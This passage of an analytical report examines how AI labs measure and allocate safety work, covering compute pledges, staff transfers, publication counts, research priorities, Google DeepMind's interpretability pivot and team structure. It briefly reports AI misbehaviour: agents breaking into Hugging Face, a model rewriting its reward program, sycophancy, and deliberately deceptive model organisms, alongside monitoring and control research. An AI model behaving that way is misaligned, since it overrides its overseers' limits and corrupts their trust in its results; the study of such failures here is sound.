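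|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 800 (20%) |

Many readers probably took the pledge to mean the last column. Its wording better fits the two columns before that, which would give the team a tenth and a fortieth as much. In effect, OpenAI promised a fixed amount and expressed it as a percentage. "Secured" is also vague, because a lab can secure chips by signing a contract years before they arrive. If OpenAI counted everything it had on order in July 2023, it had promised the team considerably more than 20% of the chips then running.

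Even the smaller readings of the pledge do not justify what Fortune's sources described. The team existed only in the first year, when growth in OpenAI's total compute had hardly begun to shrink the pledged share. Reserving 20% of existing capacity would have given the team 20 units that year, and spreading the total evenly over four years would have given it 5. OpenAI could defend a smaller amount only by saying it meant to deliver most of the compute later. The pledge allowed this because it set a four-year total and no yearly minimum. Strictly speaking, nobody can show that OpenAI broke the pledge until July 2027, more than three years after the team was disbanded.

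### OpenAI's compute in 2026

OpenAI began to publish new figures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised a September 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review in which Chen said the company had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety work, including monitoring.

Chen gave the size of the increase but not the starting point. If safety work had 3% of OpenAI's compute before, it now has between 8% and 13%. The compute came from training, so by Gan's reasoning the shift should delay new capabilities, which makes it a more serious concession than taking the same amount from, say, spare capacity at night.

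Monitoring could account for a great deal of it, though. A monitoring system watches what a model does and raises an alarm or stops it. This lowers accident risk directly, but it is an operating cost and need not teach anyone how to build a better-aligned model. In August, OpenAI said its new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

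It would be easy to mistake this 20% for a new version of the 2023 pledge, but it is a surcharge on some of the lab's work. The extra compute, as a percentage of everything the lab was already running, is

extra compute = 20% × share of the work that the system monitors

Monitoring a quarter of OpenAI's work would add 5% to its compute use, and monitoring half would add 10%. That would use up roughly the whole 5% to 10% that Chen described, leaving nothing extra for research. Even monitoring everything would use only a sixth of the new total (20 ÷ 120).

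Coverage on that scale is plausible. Chen said OpenAI now monitors all its training runs, and OpenAI reported in November that it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. The 20% figure may not apply to all of this monitoring, since OpenAI gave it for the system it runs on its riskiest work. Some of this spending also makes up for earlier neglect. According to Newsroom America, The New York Times reported that employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models properly during training.

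Chen's shift also shows how small a share of OpenAI's compute the 2023 pledge would now take. The pledge's fourth year began in July 2026. In the table's units, 5% of that year's compute is 135, which is more than the 80 the pledge requires over all four years if OpenAI reserves 20% of first-year capacity each year. OpenAI could therefore deliver the full amount in about seven months if monitoring counts as safety work. That would meet the pledge's literal terms, but the compute would go to monitoring current models rather than to the long-term alignment research the pledge was about.

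### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, which is the closest either company has come to giving an actual share. The estimate excludes the compute used to serve customers, so the percentage is higher than safety's share of all compute would be.

A single week is a poor sample for measuring safety's share of compute, because large training runs start and stop, and they use so much compute that they can change the percentage more than any decision about safety does. Suppose a lab spends 94 units on capability research and 6 on safety. If it halts half the capability work and leaves those chips idle, safety's share rises from 6% to 11% even though the lab does no more safety research. A measurement at OpenAI would have had this problem in August, when the company stopped some reinforcement learning for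 two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Constantin reports that OpenAI was running smaller training jobs and evaluations during this time to test its safeguards, which would have raised the share further.

A lab can also do good safety research with a low share of its compute. Chen and colleagues' agents needed only a single chip for each training run, a tiny fraction of what pretraining a frontier model takes. Two labs could do equally good safety research and report very different percentages because one was in the middle of a large training run. A lab also shouldn't get credit for using more compute if its researchers could have learned the same thing from a smaller model. Compute is a better measure for safety research that requires frontier models.

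### Moving engineers

Staff transfers are harder to interpret, because nearly all of them involve security. Security work mostly reduces misuse risk, because a thief can remove any safeguards from a stolen model. Some of it also lowers accident risk, since a strong barrier around a training cluster helps keep a misbehaving model inside.

In August 2026, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one unnamed person cited in The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The article doesn't give the number of engineers, and production engineers are only part of OpenAI's staff. The security lapses it describes mainly risked letting outsiders, including foreign governments, get hold of OpenAI's technology. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical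 details of many of its projects. Fixing these lapses is worthwhile, but few of the reassigned engineers will be researching accident risks, such as why a model lies.

Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to safety and security work in August. Product engineers build the applications around a model, so moving them slows new features more than research. Anthropic also transferred dozens of people who mostly trained and ran its models, and then more than 100 others in November. Those transfers probably slow capability research more.

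Mathur says the November group went to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, but not how many people went to each. The rest of the announcement suggests that many of them went to security. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun replacing other companies' software with its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also lists a mix of safety, security and alignment. The 250 people transferred therefore can't all be counted as new safety researchers.

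Transfers also have no set end date. An engineer who joins an alignment project for the six weeks before a training run may be useful, but most research takes longer. A board that approves a transfer should ask how many of the staff will still be on the project in a year.

### Counting publications

Outsiders have tried to estimate the share of each lab's research that goes to safety by counting what the labs publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to show how each company's safety share changed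 over time.

OpenAI's share of safety work was rising and Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, while Anthropic's had fallen steadily. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that people might rank it level with OpenAI if they judged only recent output.

The data are too thin to support much of this. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so in a typical year one post changes its share by about 17 percentage points. The 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Finke also warned that a paper in DeepMind's index and a post on a company's front page represent very different amounts of work.

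When Finke posted the analysis on a forum, readers found larger problems. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. Anthropic's fall could therefore be partly due to the company moving safety posts there. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

Another commenter doubted that any version could work. Labs rarely publish research that makes their frontier models more capable, because rivals would use it, but they publish a good deal of their safety research. If a lab had 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and published 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the capability projects, safety would be 10% of its research but 47% of its publications. But Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers safety's apparent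 share. Finke had heard from safety researchers there that they found it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish, which would lower that share further.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classed 1,178 (12.5%) of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 as work on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, so the 12.5% does not measure any single lab's share of safety work. Their more useful finding was that corporate research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and focused less on problems that appear once people use a system.

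Publication counts are most useful for showing what kinds of safety research a lab is willing to publish and whether that is changing. They are a very unreliable guide to the balance between safety and capability research, because the capability papers that matter for that comparison are unpublished.

### Counting people and money

Headcounts avoid the problem of secrecy because they include researchers who publish nothing. They work best for large changes. OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, and over roughly the same period about half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence left. If OpenAI replaced none of them, their share of the company fell to about a quarter of what it had been. It may have hired others, or counted people in other teams as doing similar work, but it would need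 many such people to reverse a fall that large.

In August 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote that it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year, which means it nearly doubled in about 20 months. Without knowing the team's size or how fast Google DeepMind grew as a whole, we can't tell whether safety's share of staff rose or fell.

AI agents are making headcounts less useful. OpenAI's average of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human one hides wide differences. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000, as Constantin reported. Suppose safety researchers are 10% of a lab's staff but get only one agent-workday for each day they work, while everyone else gets 3.1. Their share of the total work is then about 5%:

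(10 × 2) ÷ (10 × 2 + 90 × 4.1) = 5.1%

A lab could give its safety team far more agents than anyone else while hardly changing the team's headcount, so any future staffing figure should come with the compute those staff use for their agents.

Financial accounts are the most reliable source but the least detailed. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, broke down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies' figures come from documents they published when they sold shares. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's figures from press reports. It added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total expenses, and inferred the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin.

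| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

None of the three has a line for safety, but the breakdown still lets us convert one percentage into another. If Anthropic's 6% had applied throughout 2025, safety research would have used about $246 million of the company's $4.1 billion in research and development compute. That is 3.6% of all its compute and 2.5% of its expenses, before adding the researchers' pay. A company could truthfully publish any of these three percentages, so readers comparing labs would need to know which one each lab used.

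### A pledge that outsiders can check

A pledge about safety spending needs a numerator, a denominator, a period and an auditor. Recent figures leave at least one of these out.

| | Numerator | Denominator | Period | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | Superintelligence alignment, later all safety work | Compute "secured to date" | Four years, with no yearly minimum | None named |
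| OpenAI's 2026 shift | Safety work, including monitoring | "Computing resources" | Not stated | None named |
| Anthropic's 2026 estimate | Safety work | Research and development compute | One week | Anthropic's own estimate |

The easiest way to inflate safety's share of compute is to count too much work as safety. A lab should report research, monitoring and security separately, and say in advance how it will classify projects that also improve the product. Westover and Sheffield's rule, which counts doubtful cases as capability research, is a sensible default here too. The lab also has to choose whether to calculate the share from all its compute or only the part it uses for research. It should measure compute in calculations or cost, because counting chip-hours would let it fill the safety budget with old, slow chips.

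The audit period should be short enough for someone to notice a shortfall while the team still exists, but long enough that one large training run doesn't determine the result. Three months is probably about right. The auditor needs access to records from the software that assigns jobs to chips. Those records would also show which requests the lab turned down or left waiting, information that would have settled much of the argument about Superalignment's compute.

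A checkable version of the 2023 pledge might read: "In every quarter until July 2027, at least 10% of the computation we use for research and development, including pretraining, will go to research on accident risk. Monitoring, security and product testing do not count. A named outside auditor will publish the result within 60 days, along with the share of safety researchers' compute requests that we refused." The 10% is only an example, and a lab might have good reasons for a lower number.

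## Choosing which accident problems to study

A lab with a protected budget for safety research still has to decide what to spend it on. Nobody knows how hard it will be to align very capable systems, and a project that would be invaluable if alignment is hard could be wasted if it is easy. In their published reasoning about this choice, Anthropic starts from how difficult alignment might be, and Google DeepMind starts from how it expects AI to develop.

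### Anthropic's portfolio

In *Core views*, Anthropic proposed spreading its research across its optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios because it found even the near future of AI very hard to predict. It divided alignment research into two kinds. *Alignment capabilities* research develops methods for making models behave better, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI. *Alignment science* tests whether those methods have worked and will keep working in stronger models.

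If alignment proves easy, better training methods may matter most, because they would bring useful products sooner and reduce everyday harms. Anthropic might then move some of its effort to helping policymakers with structural risks. If alignment is hard but solvable, the best research to pursue depends on how hard it is. At the easier end, researchers could make steady progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, Anthropic thought its most promising option might be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network into steps that people can understand. If alignment is close to impossible, the most valuable research is work that convincingly shows that safety methods fail.

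Anthropic listed six directions in 2023, including interpretability, scalable oversight and the study of AI's effects on society. The fourth was *process-oriented learning*, which rewards a model for following steps that people understand and approve of, so that it is not rewarded for reaching the right result through deception. The fifth traced a model's behaviour back to its training data, to find out whether a worrying answer repeated training text or reflected a lasting tendency. The sixth was to deliberately train bad traits such as deception into small models that were too weak to do harm.

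Anthropic argued for interpretability research because good test results can be ambiguous. If the work on oversight and process-oriented learning succeeds, the resulting models should pass even very hard tests. But a model that was good at pretending to be aligned would pass them too, so passing could mean that alignment is easy or that the situation is about as bad as it could be. Anthropic thought it would be very difficult to tell these apart by looking inside the model, but that other methods had almost no chance of doing so.

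### How beliefs change the ranking

*Core views* assigns no probabilities to the three cases, but a lab needs at least rough ones to compare projects. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a lab can fund one more team and scores three research directions by how much good the team would do in each case.

| Direction | Easy | Hard | Near-impossible | Total if probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Total if probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
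|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better oversight training | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Demonstrations of danger | 0 | 2 | 9 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

To get each total, multiply the value in each case by the probability of that case and add the results. For oversight training with the first set of probabilities, this is

(0.3 × 2) + (0.5 × 6) + (0.2 × 0) = 3.6

The second set of probabilities moves 0.2 from the easy case to the near-impossible one, which reverses the ranking. If the probability of the hard case stays at 0.5, demonstrations of danger rank first once the probability of the near-impossible case passes about 0.27. Two sensible people who put that probability at 0.2 and 0.3 would therefore choose different projects, and they have little evidence to settle the disagreement.

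The best argument for a portfolio is that the first team in a direction usually learns more than the fifth, so the ranking matters less than it seems to. If a second team does half as much good as the first, for example, then under either set of probabilities the lab should fund one team in each direction before it funds a second team in any of them.

The score of 9 is also right only if somebody would act on a demonstration of danger. If governments and labs had only a one-in-three chance of responding, the 9 would become a 3, and the total in the last column would fall from 4.6 to 2.2, the lowest of the three. A lab that funds this kind of research should decide beforehand who will receive the results and what they could do with them.

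### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Shah and colleagues based Google DeepMind's 2025 plan on five assumptions. One was that AI would keep developing within the current paradigm, in which systems improve through more computing power, more data and better algorithms for learning and search. Safety methods should therefore fit into the way labs already train models. They also saw no reason for AI to stop improving at human level. Since people would struggle to supervise systems more capable than themselves, researchers need to find ways for AI to help.

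Their other three assumptions were about timing and pace. They were very unsure about timing but thought AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks could plausibly exist by 2030, so they preferred methods that a lab could use at short notice. If AI sped up AI research, safety research would have to use AI as well. Because they expected no sudden jumps in general ability, they planned for the next few steps in capability and left more distant dangers until they knew more.

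The plan that follows from these assumptions has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that does what its developers intend. This depends on *amplified oversight*, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Researchers would also search for situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those. In research on the second line, called *AI control*, researchers assume that the first has failed. They treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting its access to tools and monitoring its actions with a system that takes few resources to run, which passes suspicious actions to a more resource-intensive one.

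Shah and colleagues left some research out of the plan because it might take too long. This included formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them. They thought such research could offer greater safety and was worth funding as a long-term bet. But if every lab leaves it out of its main plan for the same reason, very little of it will get done unless somebody else pays. Governments have begun to fund it. By 2024, a British agency had committed £59 million to research on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

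Shah and colleagues also postponed work on several dangers, including *goal drift*, in which a system's goals change as it learns and reasons during use. They thought this could wait because models were still poor at learning new skills on the spot. As evidence they cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, but recent models score very highly on the original version. They had also said that labs should monitor models' ability to learn new skills to notice when goal drift became more plausible. Google DeepMind therefore has good reason to revisit the question, although high puzzle scores don't show that a model's goals will drift.

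### Goals with dates

In May 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap listed goals with target dates, which makes it easier to check than a portfolio or a list of assumptions.

| Goal | Anthropic's label | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Publish proposals for managing AI risk across the industry | Policy | 1 July 2026 |
| Explore ambitious "moonshot" security projects | Security | 15 and 30 September 2026 |
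| Check training data and Claude's behaviour against Claude's constitution | Alignment | 1 October 2026 |
| Find weaknesses in misuse safeguards better than hundreds of outside testers do | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 |
| Investigate attacks by users automatically | Safeguards | 1 January 2027 |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI look for problems in them | Cross-cutting | 1 January 2027 |
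| Strengthen security throughout the company | Security | 1 July 2027 |

Only two of the seven goals deal directly with accident risk. Under the alignment goal, Anthropic promised to assess Claude's behaviour systematically, use interpretability findings, and test its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. The central records goal covers suspicious behaviour by AI systems inside the company as well as by people. The other five goals are mostly about theft, misuse and policy.

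The roadmap's goals are weak evidence about Anthropic's research priorities, though. The company says it chose many of them because they need several departments to work together, and a public deadline helps with that. Basic research on scalable oversight needs less coordination, and nobody can promise a discovery by a set date. A board that relied only on the roadmap would miss most of the research on the hardest problems.

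Anthropic also publishes a log of changes to the goals. In May it moved the first phase of the moonshot projects from 15 May to 30 September because it thought the same staff would do more good by strengthening ordinary security. It also said early discussions had made it doubt that one idea, isolated computer networks, was feasible within a year or two. It decided against a new goal on data retention because it expected other internal processes to keep that work moving. Any of these reasons could be an excuse, but the log allows outsiders to question them.

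Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expected to have met most of its goals by then, but its target for strengthening security throughout the company is some months later.

### What the labs have published

A lab's published research shows what its plans have led to so far. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024 on ways to build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Delaney and colleagues put each paper in the category that fitted it best, then considered what a company would gain from each kind of research through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or more useful products.

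| Category | Papers | What a company gains or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful models, fewer offensive answers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts researchers, may help with rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Meets regulation, supports claims of safety |
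| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little gain, and fixes could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little gain for many years |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law, allows wider use |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Alarming publicity, possible legal liability |
| Safety of many interacting AI systems | 0 | Useful for AI agents, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
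| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | Could allow use of models that may be misaligned |

The top four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. *Model organisms* are models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them. If a company's own experiments with them show how its product could be dangerous, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent when an accident happens. The law can therefore discourage the research that would give the earliest warning, unless lawmakers protect companies that look for dangers and report them.

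Commercial incentives explain the top of the table well but the rest less well. Work on human feedback, the largest category, improves the product. Honesty would also be extremely valuable to customers, but the labs published only three papers on it. Interpretability came second despite having only indirect commercial benefits. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect its history and values more than incentives shared by all labs. The pattern may also partly reflect what the labs were willing to release, since interpretability papers are fairly harmless to publish, while a paper on robustness might help an attacker and one on honesty might help a competitor.

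The counts also depend on how the papers were found. For example, the search missed research Google DeepMind had published on how AI systems cooperate, because of details such as the first author's employer or the words in the title. The count of zero for interacting systems is therefore too low.

Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 which neglected subjects would stay neglected. They thought companies might take up control research if outsiders showed it was promising, and a year later Google DeepMind made it the second line of defence in its plan. They were also right to expect little interest in safety by design, which means replacing today's methods with fundamentally safer ones. They expected companies, except perhaps Anthropic, to remain uninterested in model organisms, which are deliberately misaligned models, but both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now plan to use them. The incentives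 against this research had not gone away, so the labs' researchers must have had enough influence, or the results must have been useful enough, to outweigh them.

### Problems that appear after release

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues counted more broadly, including papers from universities as well as companies. They used a language model to help sort safety papers into categories. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 generative AI papers for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts. They credited each institution for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

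Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with any of these subjects. None of the papers on how AI affects people's behaviour covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots, although both had already led to lawsuits. Only four papers in the collection were about moderation and filtering, which companies rely on every day to make their products safer.

Words connected with behaviour, such as "sycophancy" and "persuasion", appear in only about 0.4% of papers from both universities and companies. Companies devoted a smaller share of their papers than universities to medicine (0.6% against 1.5%) and misinformation (0.5% against 1.5%), but a larger share to factual and coding errors (1.6% against 0.8%). Customers complain most directly about such errors, so this fits the view that companies study what improves the product. However, keyword searches are crude,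 because a paper can be about a medical danger without using any of the chosen words.

Strauss and colleagues offer a commercial and an ideological explanation for the neglect of problems that appear after release. The commercial explanation is that companies hold the records of how people use their models, but publishing evidence of harm could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. They also argue that many people at the labs worry mainly about existential risk, so they look for danger inside the model and pay less attention to how people use it.

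The commercial explanation is convincing for research that needs private records. The ideological one fits less well with the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues collected. If fear of a distant catastrophe decided what labs study, we would expect them to have published more than three papers on power-seeking and more than one on model organisms. Together, the two studies suggest that labs have concentrated on the model they are about to release and neglected both the harms of products already in use and the dangers of systems that do not exist yet. Commercial pressure encourages this, but so does scientific convenience, because labs can measure and change such a model, and experiments on it give quick and clear results.

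### Google DeepMind's change of course on interpretability

The best-documented case of a lab changing its priorities began with a disappointing experiment at Google DeepMind. By early 2025 the lab's interpretability team, like much of its field, had put a great deal of work into *sparse autoencoders*. A language model's internal state at each point in a text is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would correspond to one concept, so that they could tell which concepts the model was using.

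They had no answer key to tell them whether the entries were the model's real concepts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on the team, reasoned that if the method was eventually going to reveal something as important as deception, it ought to make some useful task easier now. They chose the task of detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. For comparison they used a *linear probe*, a much simpler tool that multiplies each number in the model's state by a weight and adds up the results:

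score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the numbers in the model's state. Researchers set the weights (the w's) and the constant b using examples they have already labelled harmful or harmless, and a high score marks a prompt as harmful.

The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test included jailbreaks (wording designed to defeat safeguards) that were absent from the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous question. The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well on this test, because a detector that relied on a few real concepts should be less misled by accidental features of the training examples.

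The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single dictionary entry could not learn the training examples. One using about 20 entries learned them but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting. The team removed these differences before the main comparison. Smith and colleagues note that this slightly favoured the probe, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting to tell the prompts apart.

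Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their direction, but other studies had also found that simple methods did as well or better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that simple alternatives could match sparse autoencoders even at finding faults in data. That study is not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, both members of the Google DeepMind team, co-wrote it. Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders. They gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept using them to investigate puzzling behaviour. They turned to comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

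Later evidence supports the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an artificial test in which the researchers knew the true concepts. Three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of them, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore do well on the standard measure and still miss almost all the concepts researchers want to find.

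By the end of 2025 the team had turned this decision into a general approach, published as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would work directly on problems that must be solved for AGI to go well, rather than try to reverse-engineer whole models. It would choose problems that suited its skills and measure progress on tasks that stand in for the real goal. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its chain of thought, and invent new ones only when those fail. They could still follow their curiosity, but for a limited time and with a practical test at the end.

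In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described Anthropic research on how a Claude model behaved when it recognised that it was being tested. Simple steering, which adjusts the model's internal state directly, worked better than more complex methods. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious hope for interpretability is probably dead, and sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI is thinking.

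Some researchers think the new plan gives up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and that even Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related complaint that a team judged on practical tasks will keep whatever scores well on them and stop trying to understand the model.

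The first experiment also suited the linear probe because the team had thousands of prompts already labelled as harmful or harmless. Nobody has a labelled collection of a frontier model's secret goals, and finding dangers that nobody has thought to label was one of the main reasons for wanting to read a model's concepts. Models deliberately built to deceive may help, since their makers know what the models are hiding, but they might not resemble a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

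Even so, the change seems right for a single team. The team had tested its favourite method fairly, published a result that counted against its own work and acted on it. It is less clear whether the whole field should follow, because Anthropic's 2023 portfolio relied on interpretability to distinguish an aligned model from one that was pretending. If interpretability can't do this, its value in the near-impossible case falls. In the invented example, cutting that value from 4 to 1 lowers interpretability's total to 2.5 and puts it last under both sets of probabilities. But the lab would also have lost its best hope of finding out which case it was in, which is a reason for someone to keep working on the ambitious version.

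### Work that helps the next product

Critics can point to the publication record and the new approach to interpretability as signs that labs prefer safety research that will improve their next product. The labs' best reply is that present failures are the best evidence available, because researchers can reproduce them in current models and test remedies. Some of these failures also look like early forms of the dangers people fear. For example, Delaney and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite the program that set its own reward.

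This reply justifies studying present failures, but not choosing the ones that annoy the most customers. It also doesn't cover dangers that appear only in much more capable systems. Model organisms partly fill this gap by letting researchers study a version of a future failure in a current model. Building model organisms is also a useful sign of a lab's motives, because it doesn't improve the next product and may embarrass the company.

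A single failure, such as sycophancy, can lead to two different projects. Strauss and colleagues describe earlier research finding that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so training on their preferences can teach a model to flatter. A product team can stop once users no longer complain, but a safety team would want to know how to train a model when the people judging it reward the wrong answer. That problem will get worse as models do work that people cannot check. When a lab presents a product problem as safety research, a board can ask what the researchers would still want to find out if the complaints stopped.

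## Where safety researchers sit in the company

Whether a safety researcher can influence a release depends a good deal on whom she works for. Suppose she finds that a model due for release next week hides its own mistakes. She could find this only because someone let her test the model early. For the finding to affect the release, she also has to be free to report it without her manager softening it, and someone with the authority to delay the release has to listen.

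When safety researchers work in a separate team, their pay and promotion don't depend on the people whose models they criticise, and they can study problems that don't have to be solved for any current product. But a separate team tends to hear about new models late, and its leader has to compete with other executives for chips. If the leader loses, the whole team's work suffers.

Safety staff who sit inside the training and product teams see early versions of a model and can often get a fix into the next training run by talking to a colleague. But they lack independence, because their manager usually wants the model to ship. They are likely to drift towards problems whose solutions help it ship, and nobody has the job of asking whether the whole project should wait.

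A lab can also leave its researchers where they are and require every project to get approval from a central review group. The group can compare projects and refuse permission, but it relies on evidence from the projects themselves, and managers can go around it. For example, Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises a 2025 article in *The Atlantic*, reports that before OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023, it had discovered that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases.

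### OpenAI's separate teams

In 2023 OpenAI split its safety work by time horizon. According to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, Safety Systems worked to prevent misuse of existing models and products, while Superalignment focused on the longer term. This protected Superalignment from product deadlines, but it also meant that no product would be harmed if Superalignment got fewer chips than OpenAI had promised.

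When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. In their reply, Altman and Brockman called for "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI dissolved his team, moved the remaining researchers into other research groups and put co-founder John Schulman in charge of alignment.

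Leike went to Anthropic to continue similar work. Schulman followed in August, but said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to it. Both accounts could be true, because Leike was describing a separate team that had to ask for resources, while Schulman led alignment research after OpenAI had merged it with other research. If both are true, alignment researchers got more support after the merger, though perhaps for a different kind of alignment research.

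OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He said he left partly because the company limited what he could publish and partly because he wanted to be more independent. OpenAI moved his staff to other teams. AGI Readiness mostly did policy work, so closing it removed a group of internal critics more than it reduced accident research.

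OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was a support unit that explained the company's purpose to employees and the public, according to a spokesperson quoted by dev.ua. So it did not study how to make models do what people intend. Altman announced the team in September 2024, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had closed it and transferred its seven employees. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". Lists that group this closure with that of the Superalignment team exaggerate the damage to safety research.

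The spokesperson also said that the team's work now went on throughout the company, an explanation similar to the one OpenAI had given for ending Superalignment. Such claims are hard to check. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* reports that OpenAI called the change routine but didn't say where the staff had gone or whom they now reported to. When a lab says that everyone will take over a team's work, its board should ask which person will be accountable for it.

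### Safety under research

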